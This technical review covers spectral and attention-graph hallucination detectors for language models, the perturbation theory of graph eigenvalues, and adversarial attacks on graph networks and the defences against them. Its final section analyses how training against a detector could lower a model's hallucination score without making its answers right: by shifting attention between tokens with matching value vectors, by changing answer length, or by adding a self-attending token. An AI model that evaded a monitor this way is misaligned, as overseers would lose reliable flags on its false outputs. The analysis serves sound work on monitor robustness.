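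The headline result uses only the smoothness at layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B. With one threshold, this measure caught 213 of 217 hallucinations (98.2% recall), and 23.6% of the calls it flagged were hallucinations (its precision). It must therefore have flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls, including almost 700 of the 783 valid ones. Flagging every call would have caught all 217 hallucinations with 21.7% precision.

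| Model and measure | Caught | Calls flagged (approx.) | Precision | Precision if all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, smoothness at layer 26 | 213 of 217 | 900 | 23.6% | 21.7% |
| Llama, five measures | 212 of 217 | 620 | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| Mistral, entropy at layer 3 | 196 of 207 | 890 | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| Mistral, five measures | 189 of 207 | 490 | 38.3% | 20.7% |
| Qwen, smoothness at layer 7 | 156 of 200 | 390 | 40.0% | 20.0% |
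| Llama on finance, three measures | 528 of 613 | 650 | 81.0% | 61.3% |

Choosing 900 calls at random would have caught about 195 hallucinations, so layer-26 smoothness has some information. But its AUROC of 0.541 is close to guessing and hardly supports Noël's description of a "near-perfect" detector. In the same paper, Noël calls perplexity's recall of 99% to 100% on Qwen "illusory" because its precision only matches the base rate, yet the precision of layer-26 smoothness is only a little above that rate.

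A combination of five spectral measures gave more convincing results than single measures, reaching an AUROC of 0.900 on Mistral and catching 82.1% of hallucinations with a precision of 60.5%. The best single measures beat perplexity by less, scoring 0.777 on Llama and 0.804 on Mistral, compared with 0.71 and 0.79. On Qwen, perplexity scored 0.28, which Noël treats as a failure, but reversing the direction of the score gives 0.72. Noël chose the direction of each spectral measure from data, so perplexity's direction should be chosen the same way. The best spectral measure on Qwen would still be ahead, at 0.812.

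### Did the thresholds come from the test data?

In the tool-use study, Noël reports choosing the measure, layer, direction and threshold on 50 to 100 held-out calls. The counts in the results cover all 1,000 calls, so it is unclear whether the calibration calls were separate from them. A calibration set of that size would contain only about 10 to 20 hallucinations. Llama's 32 layers and the four measures give 128 candidates and about 265 million ways to combine five of them, so a choice based on so few examples would be very noisy. The tables describe their entries as optimized for AUROC or for recall, which suggests that Noël picked at least the combinations on the full data.

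*Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026) illustrates how much such choices can affect accuracy. It used the same measures to separate valid from invalid mathematical proofs in seven models. Accuracy was 85.9% to 95.6% when thresholds were tuned on all the data. It was 82.8% to 85.9% with nested cross-validation, which chooses the measure, layer and threshold on one part of the data and scores them on another, and 73.6% to 83.5% on a single held-out test set. Calling every proof invalid would be about 57% accurate, so the measures still carry a real signal.

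The labels in that study may also favour the detector, because they were corrected only where they differed from its output, which tends to raise a detector's score. Noël examined proofs that the detector classified as valid but the proof checker Lean had rejected, and relabelled 33 to 51 of them per model as valid. A later audit of 51 relabelled proofs attributed 64.8% of the rejections to minor structural problems or missing software libraries, but in another 13.7% of cases the model had written that its proof was incomplete.

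Most of the valid proofs were written by people and the invalid ones by models, so the detector could have learned to recognize authorship. Noël tested this by deleting steps from 40 human proofs or substituting wrong lemmas. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average HFER rose from 0.331 to 0.378, which is good evidence that authorship does not fully explain the detector's results.

The direction of the signal again differs between studies. Valid proofs had higher spectral entropy than invalid ones, but valid tool calls had lower entropy than hallucinated ones. A threshold set on one task could therefore flag valid outputs on another. Even for proofs, applying one model's threshold to another model reduced accuracy to about 50%.

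### Text length and token degrees

Hallucinated answers often differ in length from true ones, and a graph's eigenvalues change with its number of tokens, so these detectors may partly measure length. *Self-Attention as Transport* found that an answer's token count alone detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval and 0.74 on the medical dataset MedHallu. In GPT-2, the correlation between λ₂ and length was 0.78. The proof study found similar accuracy across proof lengths, but the tool-use study reports no such check.

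The transport paper tested two related measures, comparing only answers of similar length. Conductance is the weight of the edges leaving a group of tokens divided by the group's total edge weight, taken for the group where this ratio is lowest. The second measure is the second singular value of a rescaled attention map, which is high when the graph has a bottleneck. The models read answers from the datasets instead of writing their own. AUROCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.84, but the researchers used the labels to decide whether high or low values indicated an error. Hallucinated answers tended to have low conductance on HaluEval but high conductance on MedHallu.

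They then compared each graph with random graphs in which every token kept its degree. After accounting for degree, conductance dropped to between 0.51 and 0.57, while the second singular value remained at 0.72 to 0.80. Most of conductance's signal came from how much attention each token receives, even though conductance is a property of the whole graph. LapEigvals and SinkProbe measure that attention more directly. The second singular value did capture something about how the tokens connect.

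### Learning from the graph

A detector can also learn which patterns in the connections are useful, instead of relying on a measure chosen in advance. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph neural network, called CHARM, trained to do this. CHARM keeps the graph directed. Each edge has the attention weights from all heads and layers, and each token has its self-attention weights and, optionally, its hidden state at one layer. The researchers removed edges whose weights were all 0.05 or lower. In each round, the network updates each token's representation using those of the tokens it attends to. After the last round, it predicts whether a token or the whole answer is a hallucination.

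They compared CHARM with LapEigvals on Mistral-7B, using three datasets. The figures are AUROCs:

| | Film facts | Gender bias | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LapEigvals | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.736 |
| CHARM, attention only | 0.803 | 0.704 | 0.765 |
| CHARM with hidden states | 0.797 | 0.778 | 0.808 |

Attention alone did not always beat LapEigvals. To see what the connections between tokens contributed, the researchers removed them and trained the network on the separate tokens. The AUROC fell from 0.754 to 0.708 for summaries of news articles but only from 0.817 to 0.806 for arithmetic, so nearly all of the arithmetic signal was available without the graph.

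### Frequencies without a graph

A detector can also be called "spectral" without using a graph. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contextual Hallucinations in Large Language Models with Frequency-Aware Attention*, looked for answers unsupported by a supplied document. For each word the model writes, they take one row of the attention map and treat its weights as a signal, like the samples of a sound recording. The signal runs along the positions in the text at a single step, although they describe it as variation during generation. A filter keeps the rapid changes between neighbouring positions, and the detector records their overall size for each attention head.

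For example, the attention rows (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2) have the same total and entropy. One of the study's filters measures how far each weight differs from the average of its neighbours, and its output at the two inner positions is twice as large for the second row. Reordering the tokens changes this measure but would not change the eigenvalues of a symmetric attention graph.

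Logistic regression on these features, with the Fourier transform as the filter, averaged AUROCs of 0.805, 0.820 and 0.853 on three models. LookbackLens reached 0.787, 0.803 and 0.848 on the same data, so the gains are modest. The study did not include LapEigvals.

### Which changes in attention affect which detector?

If token 3 in map P shifts 0.1 of its attention from token 1 to itself, two of the four LapEigvals values change, but the Fiedler value stays at exactly 0.2 because the connection between the two pairs is as weak as before. If token 3 instead shifts 0.1 from itself to token 2, that connection strengthens and the Fiedler value rises to about 0.25. Changing map P into map Q more than doubles the Fiedler value but leaves LapEigvals unchanged.

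LapEigvals and SinkProbe respond to the average attention that particular tokens receive in particular heads, whereas the Fiedler value responds most to edges that join weakly connected parts of the text, so neither kind of detector is more sensitive in general. Averaging the heads also hides some changes from Noël's measures, because a connection can weaken in one head while it strengthens in another.

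## How do small edge changes shift a graph's eigenvalues?

In map P, moving a tenth of one token's attention either left the Fiedler value at 0.2 or raised it to about 0.25, depending on where the attention went. A formula from perturbation theory, the study of how eigenvalues respond to small changes in a matrix, predicts both results. Researchers have used versions of this formula to find a few edges whose addition or removal causes a graph-based classifier to make mistakes.

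### The first-order formula

Let v be the eigenvector for the k-th eigenvalue λ_k of an undirected graph's Laplacian, scaled so that the squares of its entries, one per node, sum to 1. The sum used for the Fiedler value then gives any of the eigenvalues:

λ_k = Σ W_ij (v_i − v_j)².

If the weight of the edge between nodes i and j rises by d, this sum gains d(v_i − v_j)². The eigenvector changes too, but for small d that contributes only a term proportional to d². To first order, then,

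Δλ_k ≈ d (v_i − v_j)².

Changing an edge's weight has a large effect on an eigenvalue if the eigenvector's entries at the edge's two ends are very different, and almost no effect if they are equal. In map P, the eigenvector for the Fiedler value is 0.5 at tokens 1 and 3 and −0.5 at tokens 2 and 4. When token 3 moves 0.1 of its attention from itself to token 2, the symmetric edge between them gains a weight of 0.05. The squared difference between their entries is 1, so the formula predicts that the Fiedler value will rise by 0.05. Tokens 1 and 3 have equal entries, so weakening the edge between them doesn't change the Fiedler value.

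The formula may overestimate the new Fiedler value but never underestimates it. After the change, the old eigenvector gives a sum of λ₂ + d(v_i − v_j)². The new Fiedler value is the minimum sum, and another set of numbers may give a smaller one than the old eigenvector does. The actual rise can therefore be smaller than predicted, and an actual fall can be larger.

The formula also assumes that no other eigenvalue equals λ_k. If one does, λ_k can change at different rates when an edge is strengthened and when it is weakened. For example, a triangle whose edges all have weight 1 has eigenvalues 0, 3 and 3. Strengthening one edge by a small amount e leaves the Fiedler value at 3 and raises the largest eigenvalue to 3 + 2e, but weakening that edge by e lowers the Fiedler value to 3 − 2e.

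Weyl's inequality limits the shift for changes of any size. Adding a symmetric matrix E to another symmetric matrix moves no eigenvalue, in sorted order, by more than the largest absolute eigenvalue of E. If one edge's weight changes by d, the graph's Laplacian changes by the Laplacian of a two-node graph with edge weight d, padded with zeros. The only nonzero eigenvalue of that matrix is 2d, so no eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian moves by more than twice the change in weight. These limits add up over several edges, so changing edge weights by 0.3 in total cannot move any eigenvalue by more than 0.6.

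Adding weight d to any edge raises the sum of the eigenvalues by exactly 2d, because that sum equals the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, and the added weight raises two of those entries by d each. The choice of edge determines which eigenvalues rise most.

Weyl's inequality fails for matrices that are not symmetric. The matrix with rows (0, 1000) and (0, 0) has two eigenvalues of 0, and changing its lower-left entry to 0.001 turns them into 1 and −1. The Laplacian in LapEigvals is not symmetric, but it is always triangular, so each eigenvalue moves exactly as far as the corresponding diagonal entry does.

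### A path with three nodes

The smallest useful example is a three-node path, with node 2 connected to nodes 1 and 3 by edges of weight 1. Its Laplacian has rows (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1), and its eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3. The Fiedler value is 1, and its eigenvector is (1, 0, −1)/√2.

Suppose we link the ends with a new edge of weight e. The squared difference between them is (2/√2)² = 2, so the Fiedler value rises by 2e, the most that Weyl's inequality allows. If we instead strengthen the existing edge between nodes 1 and 2 by e, the squared difference is only (1/√2)² = 0.5, and the Fiedler value rises by about 0.5e. The remaining 1.5e goes to the largest eigenvalue. Exact values for larger changes show where the first-order formula stops working:

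| Change to the path | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 3 |
| Link the ends with weight 0.1 | 0, 1.2, 3 |
| Strengthen edge 1–2 by 0.1 | 0, 1.046, 3.154 |
| Link the ends with weight 0.25 | 0, 1.5, 3 |
| Strengthen edge 1–2 by 1 | 0, 1.268, 4.732 |
| Strengthen edge 1–2 by 100 | 0, 1.496, 202.504 |
| Remove edge 1–2 | 0, 0, 2 |

In this graph, which edge changes matters more than how much weight changes. The Fiedler value stays below 1.5 no matter how strong the edge between nodes 1 and 2 becomes, because node 3 still has only one edge of weight 1 to the rest of the graph. Adding an edge of weight 0.25 between nodes 1 and 3 raises the value to 1.5. Removing the edge between nodes 1 and 2 lowers it to 0, although the first-order formula predicts 0.5.

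In a large graph, one edge usually has a small absolute effect on the eigenvalues, but the relative effect can be larger. For example, suppose a graph has two densely connected halves of 500 nodes each, joined by ten edges of weight 1. Its Fiedler value is about 0.04, and its Fiedler eigenvector is close to 1/√1000 on one half and −1/√1000 on the other. Another edge of weight 1 between the halves therefore raises the Fiedler value by about 0.004, or a tenth. A new edge inside either half has almost no effect on the Fiedler value.

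Many studies of graph attacks use the normalized Laplacian, which divides each edge weight by the square root of the product of its two nodes' degrees. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2. For a connected graph, adding weight d to an edge changes one of them by approximately

Δλ ≈ d [(u_i − u_j)² − λ(u_i² + u_j²)],

where u is the eigenvector with each entry divided by the square root of its node's degree. The subtracted term reflects the rise in the two degrees, and because of it a new edge can lower an eigenvalue.

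The three-vertex path 1–2–3 has normalized Laplacian eigenvalues 0, 1 and 2. Linking its ends with an edge of small weight e raises the middle eigenvalue by about e and lowers the largest by about e. Increasing the weight of edge 1–2 by any amount leaves all three unchanged, although it does change the eigenvalues of the unnormalized Laplacian.

### Choosing edges by their effect on eigenvalues

A node embedding gives each node in a network a short list of numbers, so that nodes with similar connections get similar lists. DeepWalk, a popular method, learns these lists from random walks through the network. *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2018) studies an attacker who poisons, or corrupts, the training data by adding or removing edges before DeepWalk learns from it.

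DeepWalk samples random walks, and gradients cannot pass through that sampling, so Bojchevski and Günnemann relied on an earlier proof that DeepWalk in effect approximates a matrix computed from the graph. The approximation keeps the matrix's largest singular values, which for a symmetric matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, and discards the rest. Larger discarded values make the embedding worse, so the attacker looks for edge changes that increase them.

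Recomputing a spectrum for every possible edge would take far too long. Bojchevski and Günnemann instead estimated each eigenvalue's change as

Δμ ≈ Δw (2u_i u_j − μ(u_i² + u_j²)),

where Δw is 1 for a new edge and −1 for a removed one. Their eigenvalue μ equals 1 − λ, with λ an eigenvalue of the normalized Laplacian, so this is the normalized formula with its sign reversed.

Changing a whole edge is not a small change, so the estimates had to be checked. For 5,000 random edge changes, the errors were several orders of magnitude smaller than the eigenvalues. This supports the estimates less than it seems to, because one edge hardly moves most eigenvalues of a large network, and an estimate of no change might also have come close. A better test compared predicted and actual damage to the embedding across 20,000 candidate edges. The correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for a method using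 ordinary gradients.

The resulting attack reduced the accuracy of classifiers that used the embeddings. On PolBlogs, a network of political blogs, adding 6% more edges cut classification performance by more than 23%, though removing edges did less harm. The chosen edges did not have unusual node degrees or centrality, a measure of importance in the network, so a simple rule would not have found them.

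Bojchevski and Günnemann also tested whether edge changes chosen to damage DeepWalk would harm other models. One was a graph convolutional network (GCN), a neural network that repeatedly combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. On Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, removing 6.3% of edges this way lowered DeepWalk's score by 5.2% and the GCN's by 2.3%. Removing the same number of edges chosen by centrality lowered both scores by less than 1%.

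*A Restricted Black-box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models* (Chang, Rong and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to GCNs with a method called GF-Attack. The method treats the GCN as a filter that strengthens some frequencies of the node features and weakens others, with the frequencies given by the graph's eigenvectors. GF-Attack scores an edge by how much it would increase the part of the filter that a low-rank approximation leaves out. It needs the graph and the node features, but not the model's weights, its predictions or the correct labels.

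The attacker could change one edge per target node. On Cora, GF-Attack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 80.2% by 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points for changing a random edge and 5.2 for a method based on reinforcement learning. On DeepWalk, Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack did slightly more damage than GF-Attack in two of the three networks. GF-Attack's score combines eigenvalues with how node features align with eigenvectors, so these results do not isolate the eigenvalues' effect.

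### The spectral-distance attack

Lin, Blaser and Wang (2022), in *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance*, made the eigenvalues themselves the target. They defined the spectral distance between a graph and its altered version as

distance = √Σ(λ_i − λ′_i)²,

where λ_i and λ′_i are the sorted eigenvalues of the two normalized Laplacians. For the three-node path, linking the ends with weight 1 turns the normalized spectrum (0, 1, 2) into (0, 1.5, 1.5), a distance of about 0.71. The attack looks for the edge changes that make this distance as large as possible within a budget, such as 5% of the number of edges.

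An edge in these networks is either present or absent, and there are far too many possible combinations to search. Lin and colleagues relaxed the problem by giving every pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1 for how much to change their edge. The distance then varies smoothly with these numbers, so gradient steps can increase it. After 100 steps, they treated each number as the probability of changing that edge and drew the final changes at random.

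The gradient requires the derivative of each eigenvalue, which exists only if the eigenvalue differs from all the others. Networks with symmetries, such as the triangle, have repeated eigenvalues, so Lin and colleagues added a tiny amount of random noise to the graph.

The slowest part is finding the eigenvalues at every step, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes. A faster version keeps only the 128 smallest and 64 largest eigenvalues. It recomputes them every ten steps and uses a first-order estimate in between. On Cora this cut the running time from 213 to 75 seconds.

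Lin and colleagues tested the attack on a GCN that classified nodes in two citation networks, Cora and Citeseer, and two social networks, Polblogs and Blogcatalog. Besides random changes and GF-Attack, they compared it with DICE, a rule that removes edges within classes and adds edges between them. The table gives the percentage of test nodes that the GCN misclassified when each attack could change 5% of edges:

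| Network and time of attack | No attack | Random | DICE | GF-Attack | Spectral distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, after training | 18.4 | 18.9 | 20.5 | 19.8 | 22.0 |
| Citeseer, after training | 29.5 | 30.1 | 30.8 | 31.1 | 31.4 |
| Polblogs, after training | 12.8 | 15.3 | 20.2 | 17.9 | 21.2 |
| Blogcatalog, after training | 27.6 | 28.0 | 32.9 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Cora, before training | 18.4 | 18.9 | 20.7 | 19.5 | 22.2 |
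| Citeseer, before training | 29.5 | 30.9 | 31.0 | 30.6 | 33.8 |
| Polblogs, before training | 12.8 | 12.6 | 24.6 | 20.2 | 23.4 |
| Blogcatalog, before training | 27.6 | 27.7 | 30.6 | 33.4 | 47.8 |

On Cora, the attack after training raised the error rate by 3.6 percentage points, about seven times as much as random changes did. Poisoning Blogcatalog had by far the largest effect, raising the error rate from 27.6% to 47.8%, while random changes had almost none. But Blogcatalog has about 172,000 edges, so changing 5% of them means roughly 8,600 changes, compared with about 260 on Cora.

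Some of the gains are small. On Citeseer after training, the spectral attack beat GF-Attack by 0.3 points, or three of the 1,000 test nodes. In the poisoning test on Polblogs, DICE, which had the advantage of using the labels, did more damage than the spectral attack. The faster version of the spectral attack was slightly weaker throughout, and on Citeseer after training it did less damage than GF-Attack or DICE.

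### Do the eigenvalue shifts cause the errors?

The random changes used the same budget, so the number of changed edges alone does not explain the damage. But edge changes that shift the eigenvalues also alter the eigenvectors and the neighbours of particular nodes, and any of the three could cause the classifier's errors. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their attack does not control the eigenvectors.

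They also cite theoretical work that gives an upper bound on a GCN's generalization gap, the difference between its error on training data and on new data. The bound rises with the largest eigenvalue, so raising that eigenvalue allows a larger gap but does not guarantee one.

Shifting the spectrum also strengthened five attacks that already aimed to increase the classifier's errors. When each attack tried to increase spectral distance as well as errors, it did more damage in 18 of 20 comparisons across the four networks, usually by one or two percentage points. The largest gain was on Cora, where the error rate under the strongest poisoning attack rose from 42.7% to 48.9%. However, the five original attacks did more damage than increasing spectral distance alone in 17 of 20 comparisons.

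Lin and colleagues found that one combined attack added more edges between classes than the original version did. It also produced smaller low eigenvalues and larger high ones. If the classes were weakly connected parts of the graph, the first-order formula would suggest that new edges between them should raise the low eigenvalues instead. The classes may not match such parts, or other edge changes may have outweighed this effect.

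Later work shows that a model's internal representations can change without changing its answers. *PEANUT* (2026) describes an attack that uses eigenvectors, without needing gradients or model weights, to find the change to a graph that most alters the nodes' representations. *PEANUT* notes that the attack cannot control where the alteration goes. If each node's highest-scoring class stays the same, the predictions do not change.

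Errors can also rise while the spectrum stays the same. In *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) changed node features but no edges. For a simplified GCN without nonlinear steps, they proved that the most damaging change of a given total size has two independent parts. The graph determines how much each node changes, in proportion to the square root of its degree, and the model's weights determine the direction, which is the same for every node.

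The attack needs no gradients. On Cora and Citeseer, it did more damage than two established attacks in all 20 comparisons. On networks with continuous features, changes computed for one model had 97% to 104% of their original effect on four other types of model.

Mafi and colleagues say there has been little earlier work on spectral attacks. Other recent research uses spectral changes for training or analysis. *LapDDPM* (2025) trains a generator of single-cell biological data on graphs whose edge weights are deliberately altered along an approximate gradient of an eigenvalue, which makes the generator less sensitive to these changes. The edge weights are continuous, so the method does not need the final random draw that Lin and colleagues use.

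*On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) compared several ways of choosing 20 edges to change. The differences between these methods narrowed in the deeper layers of a GCN. One possible reason is oversmoothing, where repeated averaging makes the nodes' representations more alike. Which edges are changed may therefore matter less to a deep network's output than to the eigenvalues.

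### Do defences survive an attacker who knows about them?

Researchers responded to the success of these attacks by proposing many defences, including a spectral one called SVD-GCN. It replaces the graph's matrix with a low-rank approximation before passing it to a GCN, because an early attack called Nettack mostly affected the high-frequency part of the spectrum and the approximation removes most of what Nettack adds.

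A defence of this kind works against attackers who do not know about it. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 49 defences and found that almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with full knowledge of the defence. Before running any experiments, they chose seven defences, mostly the best-known example of each type. They tuned these to be more robust than the published versions and built adaptive attacks against each.

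Robustness was 40% lower on average than under attacks designed for an undefended GCN. The robustness measure summarized accuracy over a range of attack budgets, so the figure does not mean that accuracy fell by 40%. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others offered little improvement. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some of their advantage in some settings.

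SVD-GCN failed most severely. On a version of Cora, its accuracy dropped below 24% when the attacker changed 2% of edges. The attack favoured edges whose effects survive the defence's low-rank approximation, so those effects still reached the classifier. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about three days to produce a first working version of this attack, compared with half an hour for an attack on a defence that removes edges between dissimilar nodes. They trace many failures to a common design, in which researchers find a property that separates normal edges from those added by one particular attack, then filter on it. An attacker who knows the filter can choose edges that pass it.

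Later results are more mixed. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) tested adaptive attacks on five models that apply attention to graphs, some of which use the Laplacian's spectrum to represent each node's position. The models were extremely fragile in many settings but more robust in others. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked examples, made them more robust and could take them well beyond the robustness of standard graph networks.

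Ngo, Alom and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with more than 453,000 experiments, for *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026). They report that defences cut the average error rate under Nettack from 49.1% to 32.2% for attacks after training, and from 53.6% to 23.6% for poisoning. The best defence on the citation networks, GNNGuard, held the average error rate to about 5% when attackers could change one edge per target. GNNGuard was also one of the seven defences in the earlier study, where it lost much of its apparent robustness.

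The two studies are compatible because they tested different attackers. Ngo and colleagues assumed that attackers and defenders do not know each other's methods. They compared adaptive and non-adaptive versions of one general attack and found only marginal differences, so knowing a defence may not always help an attacker. But they deliberately left out attacks tailored to a defence's particular weakness, like the one that broke SVD-GCN.

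Ngo and colleagues also found that common tests exaggerate the strength of attacks. Most studies target few high-degree nodes. When the researchers included more of them, attacks caused errors on only 5% to 28% of the high-degree nodes, even without a defence. Against defended models, a simple attack that chose edges using node degrees and features, without optimization, did the most damage in 37 of 90 settings. Some defences can also look better than they are. On one network, GNNGuard removed every edge, so changing the edges could not affect its predictions.

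High-degree nodes resist attack partly because researchers often limit the number of changed edges without regard to degree. The benchmark allowed at most five per target, which is a large change for a node with three neighbours and a small one for a node with a hundred. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the number of changes needed to misclassify a node usually grows in proportion to its degree. When Bojchevski and Günnemann set the limit at the target's degree plus three, their attack succeeded on high-degree nodes as well.

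Some recent defence papers include harder tests. Mujkanovic and colleagues released their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences, and *GPromptShield* (2026) uses about 2,700 of them to evaluate a defence for adapting pretrained graph models. These graphs can show that a defence is weak, but not that it is strong. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that SVD-GCN would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs made specifically to attack it.

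*RGDM* (2026) goes further by testing its defence against an attacker who knows how it works. The method generates extra graph structure for training a classifier, and the attacker alters the finished graph by up to 25%. The classifier still did better than without the extra structure, by a statistically significant margin on every dataset. A failed attack shows only that one search method did not find a damaging change, and the paper limits its conclusion to the attacks and amount of change it tested.

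The importance of these results also depends on what an attacker can alter. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) points out that many attacks rely on a freedom to rewrite edges that real attackers may not have. For example, someone trying to mislead a classifier of scientific papers cannot easily add citations to other people's published articles.

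## Could training shift attention spectra without correcting the answers?

An attacker who misleads a graph classifier chooses edges directly, usually in a single graph, and tries to do as much damage as possible. Training a language model against a hallucination detector instead changes edges indirectly, through weights the model uses for every text. Each token's attention must still sum to 1, and training has to move the detector's score in one direction while preserving the model's language ability.

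An attention head multiplies each token's hidden state by two trained matrices to get a query vector and a key vector, then computes its matching scores from these vectors. It uses the same matrices for every sentence, so training can't weaken the edge from "in" to "Rome" in one sentence without changing the head's maps in others, and many such changes would damage abilities that the model needs to do well on the training objective. But the shared matrices also make a shift easier, because a change that lowers the monitor's score on a few thousand training prompts may lower it on other prompts too, whereas a graph attacker has to search again for each new graph. Training can also change every edge in every head slightly, while graph attackers are usually limited to a fixed share of the edges, such as 5%.

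The spectral-distance attack moves eigenvalues as far as it can in any direction. Evading the detector only requires moving them to the side of the cutoff that the probe classifies as normal, which is easier than restoring a normal spectrum. In LapEigvals, lowering the probe's weighted sum from 2 to −2 cuts the estimated probability of a hallucination from 88% to 12%. That drop of 4 averages about 0.004 per head across 1,024 heads, while the same drop would average about 0.1 per feature in a probe with 38 features, like the sparsest version of SinkProbe.

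The shift can also be the same for true and false answers. If the sum falls by 4 for every answer, a monitor with a fixed cutoff misses most of what it used to flag, even if the model has no information about which of its answers are false.

Each row of an attention matrix sums to 1, which limits how training can change the spectra used by the symmetric detectors more than those used by LapEigvals. In a symmetric attention graph, the eigenvalues add up to the total attention that tokens place on other tokens. Training can redistribute this total among the eigenvalues, but can change it only by changing how much attention tokens place on themselves. An attacker who adds edges to a citation network doesn't face this limit. LapEigvals keeps only the largest eigenvalues of each head, and the first token's eigenvalue is never positive, so attention that moves to the first token is mostly left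 out of the detector's features.

A language model can also change the graph by writing different text, which adds or replaces nodes. *Extreme vulnerability to intruder attacks destabilizes network dynamics* (2025) studies a similar case in network science, where an adversary connects one new node to an existing network. It finds that when the adversary has a large budget, the resulting connectivity depends on the in-degree of the targeted node. In an attention graph, one added token can keep the Fiedler value low. The last token has no later tokens attending to it, so all its edges come from its own row of the attention matrix. If that token places 90% of its attention on itself, the Fiedler value of a 100-token graph can't exceed about 0.05, however the other 99 tokens' attention is distributed.

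In *Self-Attention as Transport*, controlling for answer length lowered the AUROC of spectral features by up to 0.28. A model might therefore also lower its hallucination score by writing longer or shorter answers, without changing how often it is right.

### Moving attention without changing a head's output

In the four-token map that illustrated LapEigvals, the last token places 0.2 of its attention on token 1, 0.6 on token 2, and 0.1 each on token 3 and itself. If training moves 0.3 from token 2 to token 1, the row becomes (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1). Token 2 then receives 1.2 in total instead of 1.5, so its average falls from 0.50 to 0.40. Subtracting its self-attention of 0.3 gives an eigenvalue of 0.10, half the earlier 0.20. Token 1's eigenvalue rises only from −0.45 to −0.375, so 0.10 is the new largest eigenvalue.

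Other detectors respond differently to the same change. SinkProbe's largest feature rises from 0.55 to 0.625 and its second largest falls from 0.50 to 0.40, so the detector's score could rise or fall, depending on the coefficients. The Fiedler value of the symmetric graph barely changes, from about 0.52 to 0.50.

The head's output at the last token is the weighted sum of the value vectors. Before the shift it is 0.2V₁ + 0.6V₂ + 0.1V₃ + 0.1V₄, and afterwards it is 0.5V₁ + 0.3V₂ + 0.1V₃ + 0.1V₄. The difference is 0.3(V₁ − V₂), which is zero if tokens 1 and 2 have the same value vector. In that case, everything the model computes from this head stays the same, so a false answer would still be false even though the largest eigenvalue would be half as big.

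In real models, the value vectors limit how much attention can shift without changing a head's output. The SinkProbe paper by Binkowski and colleagues cites earlier research finding that attention sinks, such as the start-of-text marker, tend to have small value vectors. If V₁ is close to zero, the shift halves token 2's contribution and adds almost nothing in its place. That changes the head's output, but the answer may stay the same because one head supplies only a small part of what later layers receive.

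Binkowski and colleagues also present evidence that their probe relies mainly on sinks that affect the output. They compared the size of the attention outputs for tokens important to the probe between hallucinated and correct answers. For Llama-3.2-3B, on both mathematics and trivia datasets, the difference was largest in the middle layers, where the probe's coefficients also peaked. They concluded that the informative sinks combine high attention with large value vectors. Moving attention away from such a token would change the head's output considerably, and the rest of the model would have to compensate.

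This evidence has gaps. Some layers did not follow the pattern. The size of an attention output depends on both the attention weights and the value vectors, so larger outputs don't necessarily mean larger value vectors. How much a shift in attention changes the output depends on the difference between the two value vectors, so moving attention between two long but nearly identical vectors would change it little.

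Training can change the value vectors as well as the attention, because trained weights produce both. If a token gets half the attention but its value vector doubles in length, its contribution stays the same. Training therefore has more freedom than the arithmetic with fixed value vectors suggests. But this freedom is limited because a head uses the same matrix to produce the value vectors for every token and every prompt, and in Llama-3.1-8B each group of four heads shares one such matrix.

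### Do a head's outputs determine its attention weights?

A 2019 debate about whether attention explains a model's predictions raised the same issue. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied text classifiers built on recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. For individual inputs, they found very different attention weights that gave nearly the same prediction, and argued that the original weights therefore could not be the explanation.

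Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had picked those weights separately for each input, without checking whether the network could have computed them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models and found that attention could sometimes differ substantially while predictions stayed similar. A simpler model did worse with the alternative weights than with the original ones, which suggested that the original weights contained useful information.

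A team that trains against a detector needs one set of model weights that works on all prompts, so being able to change attention one input at a time is only weak evidence that training could shift attention spectra without correcting the answers. But some trained models do make similar predictions with different attention, at least among small recurrent classifiers.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) defines a head's attention weights as identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. Weights can fail to be identifiable even when all value vectors differ. Suppose a head has one-dimensional value vectors, and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. The attention row (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) gives an output of 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2. The row (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) also gives 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 2, although the second token receives half as much attention.

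In general, with n tokens, a row has n weights. If the head's value vectors have d numbers each, keeping the output unchanged imposes at most d conditions on the weights, and requiring them to sum to 1 imposes one more. The row can therefore change in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without affecting the output.

The new weights also have to be positive. Softmax makes every original weight greater than zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them all positive. How far the row can move depends on its smallest weights. A head that places nearly all its attention on one sink has many weights close to zero, which can increase but have little room to decrease.

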